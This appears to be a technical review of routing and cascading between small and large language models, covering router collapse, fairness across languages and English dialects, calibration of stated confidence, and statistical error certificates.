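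A router that can't tell from a question which model will succeed has good reason to choose the model that is usually right on similar questions. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 similar questions right and model B gets 60, including 10 that A gets wrong. If the router can't identify those 10 from their text, it does best by always choosing A. Sending 10 random questions to B instead would replace about 8 right answers with 6. When the router always chooses A, all its errors against the oracle fall on the 10 questions that only B gets right. By the same reasoning, a router choosing between a phone and a server would keep whole subjects on the phone if the small model usually does well on them.

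Routers with equal accuracy can fail different people. On one benchmark, some pairs of leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of questions. Two routers typically differed in accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because each correctly answered about the same number of questions that the other missed. A company that replaces its router might see no change in overall accuracy, even though some users now get wrong answers to questions the old router handled well.

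Lu and colleagues improved routing slightly by expanding the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, using a larger model to represent the text, and retraining that model for routing. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points. The extra data alone added 0.47 points. The routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle on average, and the simple similarity lookup matched them without any retraining of the text model. Lu and colleagues suggest that further progress may require evidence from an attempted answer, as in a cascade.

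Similarity is also a poor guide to unfamiliar subjects. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, over 95% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours in the training data came from the same source dataset as the question. When the researchers removed that dataset, about 80% of the neighbours came from one other dataset, which was rarely the best guide to which model to use. A router trained without medical questions could therefore choose a model for them based on how the models did on similarly styled questions in an unrelated subject.

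### A router that failed on medical questions

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained routers to choose among four Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4, 26 and 31 billion parameters. The smallest would fit on a phone, although all four ran on data-centre processors in the study. The researchers trained the routers on 12,000 general instructions, each labelled with the smallest model whose answer earned full marks from a judging model.

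The labels assigned 79.3% of the instructions to the smallest model and 10.0%, 6.5% and 4.2% to the three larger ones. The 79.3% probably includes instructions that no model handled well, because the smallest model earned full marks on only 66.4% of this dataset and none of the four did on another 13.4%. Assigning those instructions to the cheapest model saves money, but it also trains the router to give that model requests that may need a person.

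All three routers learned to choose the smallest model almost every time, a failure known as router collapse. One of them sent 621 of 3,000 test instructions to a model that was too small and only one to a model larger than necessary. It chose the labelled model 79.3% of the time, the same score as a rule that always picks the smallest model.

Label imbalance causes this. A router trained for accuracy picks the label it considers most probable, and for a given request the odds are:

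P(largest | request) / P(smallest | request) = (0.042 / 0.793) × P(request | largest) / P(request | smallest)

The first factor on the right is about 1/19. The router will therefore choose the largest model over the smallest only if requests like this one are at least 19 times as common among instructions labelled for the largest model as among those labelled for the smallest. Simple features such as length and punctuation almost never give such strong evidence.

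Two checks support this explanation. Routers trained on random numbers instead of the text, or on shuffled labels, reached the same 79.3%. When Garg and Sagtani gave all four labels equal weight in training, the router found 54.8% of the requests that needed the largest model, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%. Equal weights stop the collapse but can't add information that the features lack. The router found on average 31% of the requests belonging to each label, and guessing would find 25%, so the result is weak evidence for their claim that a router can learn the task.

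The collapse did the most damage on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Garg and Sagtani give the router's score as 39.2% and the ceiling as about 83%. The ceiling is the accuracy of the largest model alone, so an oracle might score higher. The 39.2% also seems to be the share of questions for which the smallest model was the right choice, not the share answered correctly. The models' own accuracies give a cleaner comparison, at 42.9% for the smallest and 83.3% for the largest. At those rates, a router that sends every question to the smallest model would get about 571 out of 1,000 medical questions wrong, compared with 167 for the largest model alone. A length limit cut off 57% of the answers, so both models might do better in practice.

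One question was which supplement to recommend for a five-day-old breastfed boy. The smallest model answered "Rickets", which is the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly, so this was a clear missed escalation.

The judging model missed some medical errors too. It gave the largest model full marks on 88.8% of the questions, 5.5 percentage points more than that model answered correctly, because it scored confident, well-organised medical prose highly even when the chosen option was wrong. A developer who relied on such a judge to monitor a router would miss some of the errors that patients are least able to spot.

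Garg and Sagtani recommend detecting medical requests first and sending them to the 26-billion-parameter model by default. That model got 78.4% of the medical questions right and typically took 2.8 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 seconds for the largest model. Under this rule, the system has to recognise medical questions but doesn't have to judge how hard they are.

### A fixed model for each type of task

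Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested how much such fixed rules can achieve. Fourteen models, all reached through a remote service, answered 294 questions, 14 for each combination of seven task types and three languages. The task types included arithmetic, programming, extracting data from documents and general knowledge, but not medical advice. Lee ran everything twice with identical settings, and 5.37% of the scores changed between runs, so the main results count a model as right only if it was right both times.

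| Method of choosing | Questions right in both runs, out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each combination of type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

The oracle beat the best single model on 29 questions, which is the most that routing could gain. Choosing a model by task type recovered 21 of them, and choosing by both task type and language recovered two more. Five of the remaining six were programming problems. Beyond these 29, there were 20 questions that no model answered correctly in both runs, so they count as absolute errors but not as errors against the oracle.

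In the final version of the table, Lee gave up a few correct answers to save money. That version got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 right for $7.69.

These results probably overstate the gain to expect on new questions. Lee chose the best models and measured the gain on the same 294 questions, and picking the best of 14 models for each task type will produce some apparent gains by chance. Each task type also came from a single source, so the table may have matched models to datasets instead of to kinds of work. The best single model also depended on the scoring method, with five different models ranking first across ten reasonable methods.

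The routers in *The Routing Plateau* could also learn which model suits which type of task, yet they recovered much less of the oracle's advantage. Across the five benchmarks, the oracle was 11.4 to 37.2 points above the best single model and 10.6 to 29.4 above the best router. Lee's scoring method probably explains part of the difference between the two results, and the choice of models and questions may explain some of the rest. Still, a fixed table is a sensible starting point. It is cheap, anyone can inspect it, and a developer can assign medical questions to the large model even if the average result doesn't justify the cost. A learned router should have to beat the table on new questions before replacing it.

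### How a confidence threshold can widen gaps between groups

Routing errors can also affect some groups of people more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied models that sort inputs into categories and decline to answer when their confidence is low. Declining usually raises average accuracy on the remaining inputs, but it can widen the accuracy gap between groups. According to a survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), this happens when a model relies on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer for most people but not for everyone.

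A cascade uses the same kind of threshold. In a hypothetical example, a small model handles 900 requests from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one. It correctly answers 90% of the larger group's requests and 60% of the smaller group's. For the larger group, 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones score above the threshold. For the smaller group, the scores are unrelated to correctness, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones score above it. The large model correctly answers 90% of the requests it receives.

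| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate if the small model answers everything | 10% | 40% |
| Share of requests escalated | 26% | 50% |
| Error rate among requests the small model keeps | 2.7% | 40% |
| Final error rate, including escalated requests | 4.6% | 25% |

Among the requests that the small model keeps, the overall error rate falls from 13% to 5.3%, but only the larger group improves, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to 37. Escalating the other requests to the large model narrows the gap to about 20 points and leaves both groups with fewer errors than the small model alone. But the ratio of the smaller group's error rate to the larger group's still rises from 4 to more than 5, even though the smaller group uses the large model almost twice as often.

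Jones and colleagues found that letting a model decline to answer can still work well if it starts out equally accurate for every group. For a cascade, this suggests improving the small model for the groups it serves worst before tuning the threshold.

### Languages

There is little direct evidence on who bears the errors of routed language models. Most of it comes from a few studies published in autumn 2026, and none of them followed the users of a real product.

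Single models already perform worse in some languages than in others. *DEPART* (2026) tested seven open models in up to 63 languages and found that performance depended systematically on how well resourced a language was. A router can reduce or increase this inequality.

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested the setup closest to a phone paired with a server. It paired small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with larger ones of 3 to 4 billion from the same family, and gave them multiple-choice tasks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The cascade ranked all the small model's answers together by confidence, regardless of language, and escalated the less confident half to the larger model. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest shares of questions escalated was 30.3 percentage points in one of the nine combinations of task and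 model family, but only 3.4 points in another.

The remedy they tested escalates half the questions in each language. The table shows averages over all nine combinations.

| Language | Share escalated under one ranking | Accuracy under one ranking | Accuracy with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
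| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Hossen and colleagues conclude that English is the most clearly disadvantaged language, because it received the fewest escalations and scored 1.35 points lower than it would have with equal shares. Even so, under the single ranking the system got 39% of English questions wrong, compared with 52% of Urdu ones. Giving each language an equal share of escalations would widen that gap from 13.2 points to 14.9, because it would move escalations from the languages with the most errors to the one with the fewest.

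The three counts also differ widely on the study's knowledge and reasoning questions. With the Qwen3 models, the cascade got only 24.9% right, no better than escalating half the questions at random. The larger model alone got 29.3% right, and an oracle with the same budget got 36.2%. The cascade was therefore 4.4 points behind the larger model and 11.3 behind the oracle, but about 75% of its answers were wrong. Better routing between these two models wouldn't have been enough for most users with these questions, who needed a much stronger model or another source of help.

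A threshold chosen in English may also work badly in other languages. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict from a model's internal state, before it answered, whether it would solve a mathematics problem. Programs trained only on English could still rank problems usefully in nine other languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Thai, but their scores matched actual success rates less closely. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success in English but a 60% chance in another language. A threshold of 0.75 would keep requests with that score on the local model in both languages, but those in the second language would fail twice as often. Training on the same total number of problems, divided among ten languages, reduced the calibration error by 38 to 69%.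 This remedy takes little extra work, though the evidence covers only translated mathematics problems.

Even a router that only has to recognise the language can concentrate its errors in one language. *PolyRoute* (2026) examined a router that sends English text to one model and everything else to a multilingual model. The router sent 313 of 322 non-English items (97%) to the multilingual model, and the nine it misrouted were all in Turkish. These errors didn't lower overall accuracy, which was 77.3% with or without the router, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have had no reason to check Turkish.

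### Varieties of English

Differences within a language can also affect routing. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) tested a router that treats short requests as easy and sends them to weaker models. The test compared 37,704 sentences by people learning English with corrected versions. The router sent the learner's version to a weaker model than the corrected version in 1,272 cases and to a stronger one in 474. In the other 95% of pairs, both versions went to the same tier.

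Learners of English often leave out small words such as articles and prepositions. African American English can also omit auxiliary verbs, so "When did it air?" becomes "When it air?" The question means the same but is shorter, so it looks easier to the router. Koul used software to rewrite 279 factual questions in African American English and Indian English. The router moved 68 of the African American English versions down and 42 up. For Indian English, it moved 101 down and 34 up. Measures such as sentence structure and reading level showed no consistent pattern, and some favoured the non-standard versions. Length may matter in trained routers too, since Garg and Sagtani found it was among the strongest influences on theirs.

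Koul then checked whether the moves caused wrong answers, using a 1-billion-parameter model for the phone, an 8-billion-parameter one for a nearby server and Claude Opus for the cloud. The moves made no significant difference to accuracy. On the questions moved down, accuracy for African American English was 43.0%, compared with 42.3% at the tier that the standard version would have reached. For Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%. The questions were short and similar in length, so more varied requests might give a different result. For now, the study supports the claim that access to the stronger models is unequal, but not the claim that the router causes extra errors.

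The models themselves caused a much larger difference:

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters (phone) | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| 8 billion parameters (nearby server) | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus (cloud) | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

Sending every question to the cloud would raise accuracy for all three varieties, but would also widen the gap between standard and Indian English from 1.8 points to 11.8. A developer who measures only missed escalations would overlook this gap, because it consists of questions that the large model gets wrong too. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) similarly found, in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, that a model with better overall performance doesn't necessarily perform more equally across languages.

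## Eleven small models that state their own confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score for a cascade is to prompt the small model for one, from 0 to 100, along with its answer. This stated confidence requires only a few extra tokens and works with any model, including those whose internal probabilities the developer can't see.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether the confidence small models state can show which of their answers to trust. Shen ran eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one MacBook Air. The models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, where the wrong options include popular misconceptions. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option came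 first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options, which cut the score for always picking A to 24.8%.

Shen's system passes doubtful answers to a person rather than a larger model, so the study has no missed escalations to count. Its main results still apply to a cascade, which also needs a confidence score to identify doubtful answers.

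### High confidence at every level of accuracy

Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both question sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to the high confidence that all the models stated. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Right on ARC | AUROC on ARC | Right on TruthfulQA | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
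|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 33.7% | 0.52 | 22.4% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 63.5% | 0.53 | 41.6% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.58 | 69.2% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.8% | 0.54 | 50.7% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.2% | 0.51 | 67.1% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.66 | 78.5% | 0.63 |

AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across the eleven models. Even the best result is below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in most studies of factual questions. A model's accuracy did not predict its AUROC. Gemma 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its confidence was almost useless for identifying the 11% it got wrong. Rewording the prompt for three of the models made little difference.

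Apple's phone model has the same problem. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the general model that Apple offers to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, its AUROC was 0.47, and 68% of its answers were both confident and wrong. Three other models of similar size had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. Users would struggle to spot the errors. A classifier given 15 visible features of the Apple model's confident answers, such as length and hedging words, barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55).

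Asking each question five times and keeping the answer only when the replies agreed worked much better. In a test on 103 factual questions, it cut the share of confident wrong answers from 57.3% to 4.9%. Of the answers it kept, 82.8% were right, compared with 42.7% of all answers before. But it kept only 28.2%, so a cascade would escalate almost three quarters of such questions after the phone had answered each one five times. Pandey and colleagues didn't record the version of Apple's operating system, so their figures may not describe the models that Apple announced in June 2026. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) also found that agreement between repeated answers was a useful signal in small models, and that acting on it used more tokens in all 35 combinations of model and dataset.

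### Temperature and Platt scaling

The obvious remedy for a model that says 95% and is right 40% of the time is to correct its numbers. A developer collects some questions with known answers and fits a formula that turns stated confidence into a more realistic figure. The two usual formulas work on the log-odds of the stated confidence *c*:

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

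Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T*, called the temperature:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number *a* and then adds another, *b*:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The added *b* can move all the scores up or down together. With values chosen here for illustration, the formulas give these results:

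| Stated confidence | Temperature scaling, T = 4 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5 and b = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 37% |
| 85% | 61% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 12% |

Shen fitted the formulas on 200 questions from each set and tested them on the rest, measuring expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For the smallest Gemma model on ARC, the error was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

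### What a correction cannot do

Both formulas are strictly increasing, so a higher stated confidence always gives a higher corrected one. (For Platt scaling this requires a positive *a*, which Shen found in every case.) Shen proves that no strictly increasing correction can improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The correction never changes whether a model's right answer scores higher than, lower than or the same as one of its wrong answers. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it stays exactly the same.

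Changing the threshold after Platt scaling doesn't help, because some threshold on the original stated confidence would have kept the same answers, with the same coverage and errors. In the table, keeping every answer with a Platt score of at least 24% is the same as keeping every answer with a stated confidence of at least 85%. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. After Platt scaling, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model had a calibration error of only 0.022 on ARC, but its AUROC was still 0.52, which is close to chance.

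*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) shows the same effect across languages. It measured the share of questions that models could answer in African languages without exceeding their English error rate. Platt scaling, fitted separately for each language, reduced calibration error but left that share unchanged.

After correction, a developer who wants each kept answer to have at least a 90% chance of being right can set the threshold at 90%, which would be a mistake with the raw numbers. Another common correction method, isotonic regression, fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve. It was about as accurate as Platt scaling in Shen's tests, but it merged an average of 20 confidence levels into about five, which left fewer thresholds to choose from.

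Temperature scaling has a further limit. Suppose a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. Its log-odds are all positive, and dividing a positive number by a positive temperature leaves it positive. Every corrected score is therefore still above 50%, and so is their average. Since accuracy is below 50%, the calibration error must be greater than:

50% − accuracy

The half-billion-parameter Qwen model got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so temperature scaling couldn't reduce its error below 0.276. The best temperature left the error at 0.283, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060 by moving the scores below 50%. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was the highest that Shen allowed. The remaining error was within one percentage point of the combination's own minimum in five of those eight, and within about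 three points in the other three.

### A certificate for the error rate

A low error rate on a few test answers may be luck. Shen uses a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 to work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If a threshold keeps *n* answers and *k* of them are wrong, the upper limit is the error rate *r* at which seeing *k* or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance. With no errors, this becomes:

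(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the threshold is fixed in advance, finding no errors in 50 kept answers gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. A single error raises the limit to 9.1%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 kept answers without an error.

A developer who tries many thresholds and picks one that passes needs a stricter test, because one of them may pass by chance. Shen divides the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%, and the upper limit on the error rate after 50 answers without an error rises from 5.8% to 11.3%.

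Shen looked for thresholds with a certified error rate of at most 20% and found them in only three of the 22 combinations.

| Model and question set | Answers kept | Error rate among them in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B on ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 7B on ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 14B on TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

None of the models small enough to run comfortably on a phone qualified. In the first row, the threshold had little effect because the model was accurate enough to answer nearly every question. In the third, the threshold cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% by sending more than half of the questions to a person. One question sent to a person was a legal question about domestic violence. The model had stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer, but Platt scaling lowered this to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%.

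No combination was certified at 10%, although Qwen 14B was wrong on only about 8% of the ARC questions. The calibration set was too small to prove that the true error rate was below 10%. If the search covers 20 thresholds and the model keeps all 200 answers, it can make at most eight errors, or 4%, and still pass. A model with a true error rate of 8.1% would need roughly 2,000 questions for an even chance of passing. *RouteNLP* (2026) had a similar problem with 500 examples. The target failure rate for its cascade was at most 5% and the measured rate was 4.2%, but the true rate could plausibly have been from 2.5% to 6.6%.

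The meaning of an error limit also depends on which requests it counts. If a small model keeps 10 of 100 requests and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20% of the requests it kept but 2% of all requests. Shen's certificate limits the first figure. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the second, which makes it possible to divide one error budget among the models in a three-stage cascade and see which stage exceeds its share. The budget in the paper's main comparison allowed accepted errors on 45% of all requests. When all three models were unsure, the system still gave the user its most confident answer, and errors in those answers didn't count towards the budget, so a developer could meet such a limit and still serve many users badly.

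### Moving a threshold to another task

Shen's certificate holds only if future questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions. To see what happens otherwise, Shen took thresholds chosen for a 20% error rate on ARC and used them on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Answers kept | Error rate | Answers kept after temperature scaling for each task | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
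| Qwen 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |
| Gemma 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

All five models exceeded the limit. Fitting a separate temperature for each task brought Gemma 12B, whose scores gave some indication of its errors, to within one percentage point of the limit. It did not help Llama 8B, which kept nearly every question and got half of them wrong.

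Earlier results were more hopeful. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of escalating from small models to large ones in more than 1,500 settings. It found that the spread of confidence scores depended more on the model and the scoring method than on the questions, and that existing calibration data could help set up routing for a new dataset. But this stability is part of the problem with stated confidence. If a model's scores have the same spread on easy and misleading questions, a threshold will let it answer about the same share of both, however many of its answers are wrong. An app with a threshold tuned on general knowledge could fail this way when users start asking about medicines.

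### An exam-scoring cascade

Some small models do give useful estimates of their own confidence. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades for marking students' mathematics at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. Each student discussed a problem with a chatbot, and a model then decided whether the conversation showed that the student understood a particular idea. Three experts had made the same 2,100 decisions, and the study treated their majority view as correct.

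The study paired a small and a large model from each of three companies. All six ran on servers, and the small ones were commercial models that are probably far more capable than any model that runs on a phone. Kappa measures agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro |
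|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Different confidence values it used | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Decisions escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Agreement, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Agreement, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Agreement, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Saving compared with the large model | 76% | 49% | 81% |

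The Claude cascade cost 76% less than Opus alone. The difference in agreement was too small to distinguish from chance, though the true loss could be as large as 0.039. Haiku alone was close to Opus, so the cascade had only a small gap to close.

Flash-Lite stated almost the same confidence every time, and its cascade was measurably worse than Gemini Pro. Burleigh calls its confidence uninformative, which is a little harsh, because escalating the 13% of decisions with a confidence below 99% raised agreement from 0.740 to 0.783. But Flash-Lite used only three confidence values and the threshold was already near the top of the scale, so the developer could not escalate a few more doubtful cases. GPT nano's stated confidence, by contrast, was too low, so nearly half of the decisions went to the large model.

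Stated confidence may also work better for marking against a written rubric than for recalling facts, because the model is given everything it needs. Haiku's AUROC fell to 0.62 on the tenth of decisions where the experts disagreed. Opus did only moderately well on the cases that Haiku escalated, with an agreement of 0.471, so a teacher might better serve students whose explanations are hard to judge.

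### Training a model to state better confidence

A correction applied after the fact can't change the order of a model's scores, but further training can. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. An existing method rewards the model for each answer as follows, where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

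reward = z − (c − z)²

A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. But a model learns only from the outputs it produces, and Qwen hardly ever stated low confidence, so training could rarely reward it for doing so.

The team therefore added a step beforehand to teach the model to use the whole scale. They had it answer each problem 50 times, then set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the share of attempts that were right and that answer's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target was 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones.

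With the reward alone, average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 to 0.82, and the extra step raised it to 0.86. Under Shen's certification method with a 10% error limit, the share of mathematics questions that the model could keep doubled from 31% to 63%. Results were much weaker on other subjects. Even with a 20% error limit, the model could keep only 20% of the questions, though it could keep none without the extra step.

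Wang and colleagues also certified a cascade, which pairs the local model with a stronger one, Qwen3.7-Flash. With missed escalations limited to 2% of all requests, the cascade escalated 39% of mathematics questions, and its overall accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 82.6% for the stronger model alone. This is encouraging for a local maths tutor. A general assistant would need similar training in every subject where its errors matter, and many of those subjects have no automatic way to check an answer.

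### Comparing two models' scores

In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that calibration improved cascades. They paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one. The calibrated cascade beat the uncalibrated one on all five sets of questions, which covered programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge. This doesn't contradict Shen's proof, because Hao and Lu's system compares the scores of two models.

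The system first sorts questions with known answers into groups by the small model's confidence. For each group, it subtracts the small model's average confidence from the large model's. The difference, called the confidence advantage, estimates how much escalation would help. When a new request arrives, the small model answers it, and the system looks up the advantage for that level of confidence. The large model runs only if the advantage is high enough.

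In a hypothetical example, the small model is overconfident and the large one is well calibrated:

| | Small model | Large model | Advantage | Small model, corrected | Advantage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 70% | 25 points |
| Group B | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 50% | 20 points |

The correction is strictly increasing, so the small model is still more confident on group A than on group B, and a threshold on its score alone would still escalate group B first. But the large model's advantage, which was greater on group B before the correction, is now greater on group A. If the corrected figures match the models' real accuracy, escalating 100 questions from group A produces 25 more right answers, and escalating 100 from group B produces 20 more. The system can act on this because it has information about the large model that the small model's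 score doesn't contain.

Hao and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed, averaged over all possible budgets. Random choice scores 0.5. Their calibrated cascade scored 0.70 on general knowledge and 0.75 on mathematics. The best version of a router from RouteLLM scored 0.55 and 0.62, though it had to choose a model before seeing an answer. The cascade's confidence scores came from the models' token probabilities, not from stated numbers. Stated confidence with only three values, like Flash-Lite's, would give the system three groups to compare.

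A low advantage can also mean that both models are likely to fail, so the system still needs a separate check that the small model's answer is good enough to use.

### A limit set before the model answers

A router can also have a guaranteed error limit. Uddin and Bauer (2026) presented such a router in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a paper at a student workshop of the ACL, the main computational linguistics conference. The router chose between Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4, which both ran on servers and differed in cost by a factor of about 24.

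A simple classifier reads the request and estimates the chance that the small model can keep it without a missed escalation. The Clopper-Pearson method then sets a threshold using a separate set of questions. This guarantees, with 90% confidence, that missed escalations will make up less than a chosen share of the requests the small model keeps.

| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
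|---|---|---|
| Chosen limit | 30% | 20% |
| Requests kept by the cheap model | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Missed escalations among them | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Missed escalations if the cheap model keeps everything | 35.4% | 21.6% |
| Saving compared with GPT-4 alone | 35% | 87% |

An ordinary threshold, tuned on a separate set of questions without a safety margin, kept 59.6% of the mathematics questions and slightly exceeded the limit, at 31.7%. The guaranteed router met both limits, but the limits were very loose. On general knowledge, Mixtral alone would have come close to meeting the 20% limit. Out of 1,000 such requests, the router missed about 172 escalations, compared with 216 if everything had gone to Mixtral. These counts exclude questions that both models got wrong.

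A stricter limit needs a much better classifier. If π is the share of all requests that are safe to keep and α is the limit, the router has to keep safe requests at a higher rate than unsafe ones by a factor of at least:

C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (π × α)

For Mixtral on general knowledge, π is 0.784, so a 20% limit requires a factor of 1.1 and a 5% limit requires 5.2. Uddin and Bauer consider anything above 2 usually out of reach for their simple classifier. Phi-2, the closest of their models to phone size at 2.7 billion parameters, would need a factor of 4.4 at the 20% limit. With this formula, a developer can use a sample of graded answers to find out whether the small model is too weak for the task before building a router.

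The guarantee depends on new requests resembling the calibration questions, and the developer needs graded answers from both models to the same questions. The method takes the lowest threshold that passes, without Shen's correction for trying many thresholds. The researchers justify this by assuming that the share of missed escalations falls steadily as the threshold rises, which it did in over 99% of steps on both question sets. A stricter search from the highest threshold downwards would avoid that assumption. The researchers tested only one random split of the data.

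The limit also applies to all kept requests together, not to each kind separately. Suppose the cheap model keeps 1,000 requests under a 20% limit, and 50 of them are about medicines. If 30 of those 50 are missed escalations, along with 160 of the other 950, the total is 19% and the router meets its guarantee. Yet 60% of the people asking about medicines got a wrong answer when the larger model would have given a correct one. A developer can set a separate limit for medical questions, but must then collect enough graded medical answers to certify it.

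## Two-model cascades and learning when to defer

A threshold on the small model's confidence ignores the large model, which may do no better on the same request. Such thresholds go back to research on machines that read printed characters and had no second model to turn to. Chow's rule, best known from a 1970 paper, determines when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed amount α, an answer with a chance *p* of being right has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Rejection is cheaper when:

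*p* < 1 − α

At α = 0.2, the machine rejects every character that it has less than an 80% chance of reading correctly. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) derives the same rule for language models by applying a fixed penalty whenever the small model defers to the large one.

A fixed penalty makes sense if a clerk reads all the rejected characters equally well, but large language models are less even. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule for a two-model cascade escalates when:

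P(large model right) − P(small model right) > *c*

The left side is the gain from escalating. The cost of calling the large model, *c*, is in the same units as errors, so at *c* = 0.10 a call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. Two hypothetical requests show how the rules can disagree:

| Request | Small model right | Large model right | Gain | Chow's rule, 70% threshold | Gain rule, c = 0.10 |
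|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure date | 50% | 55% | 5 points | Escalate | Keep |
| A dose calculation | 75% | 95% | 20 points | Keep | Escalate |

No real system knows these probabilities exactly, but mistakes on borderline requests do little damage because the loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the gain and *c*. That loss is 0.05 for escalating the date and 0.10 for keeping the dose calculation on the local model.

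### When the small model's confidence is enough

Confidence alone works as well as the gain rule if it ranks requests in the same order as the gain does. This happens, for instance, when the large model is equally reliable on every request, because the gain then depends only on the small model's chance of being right.

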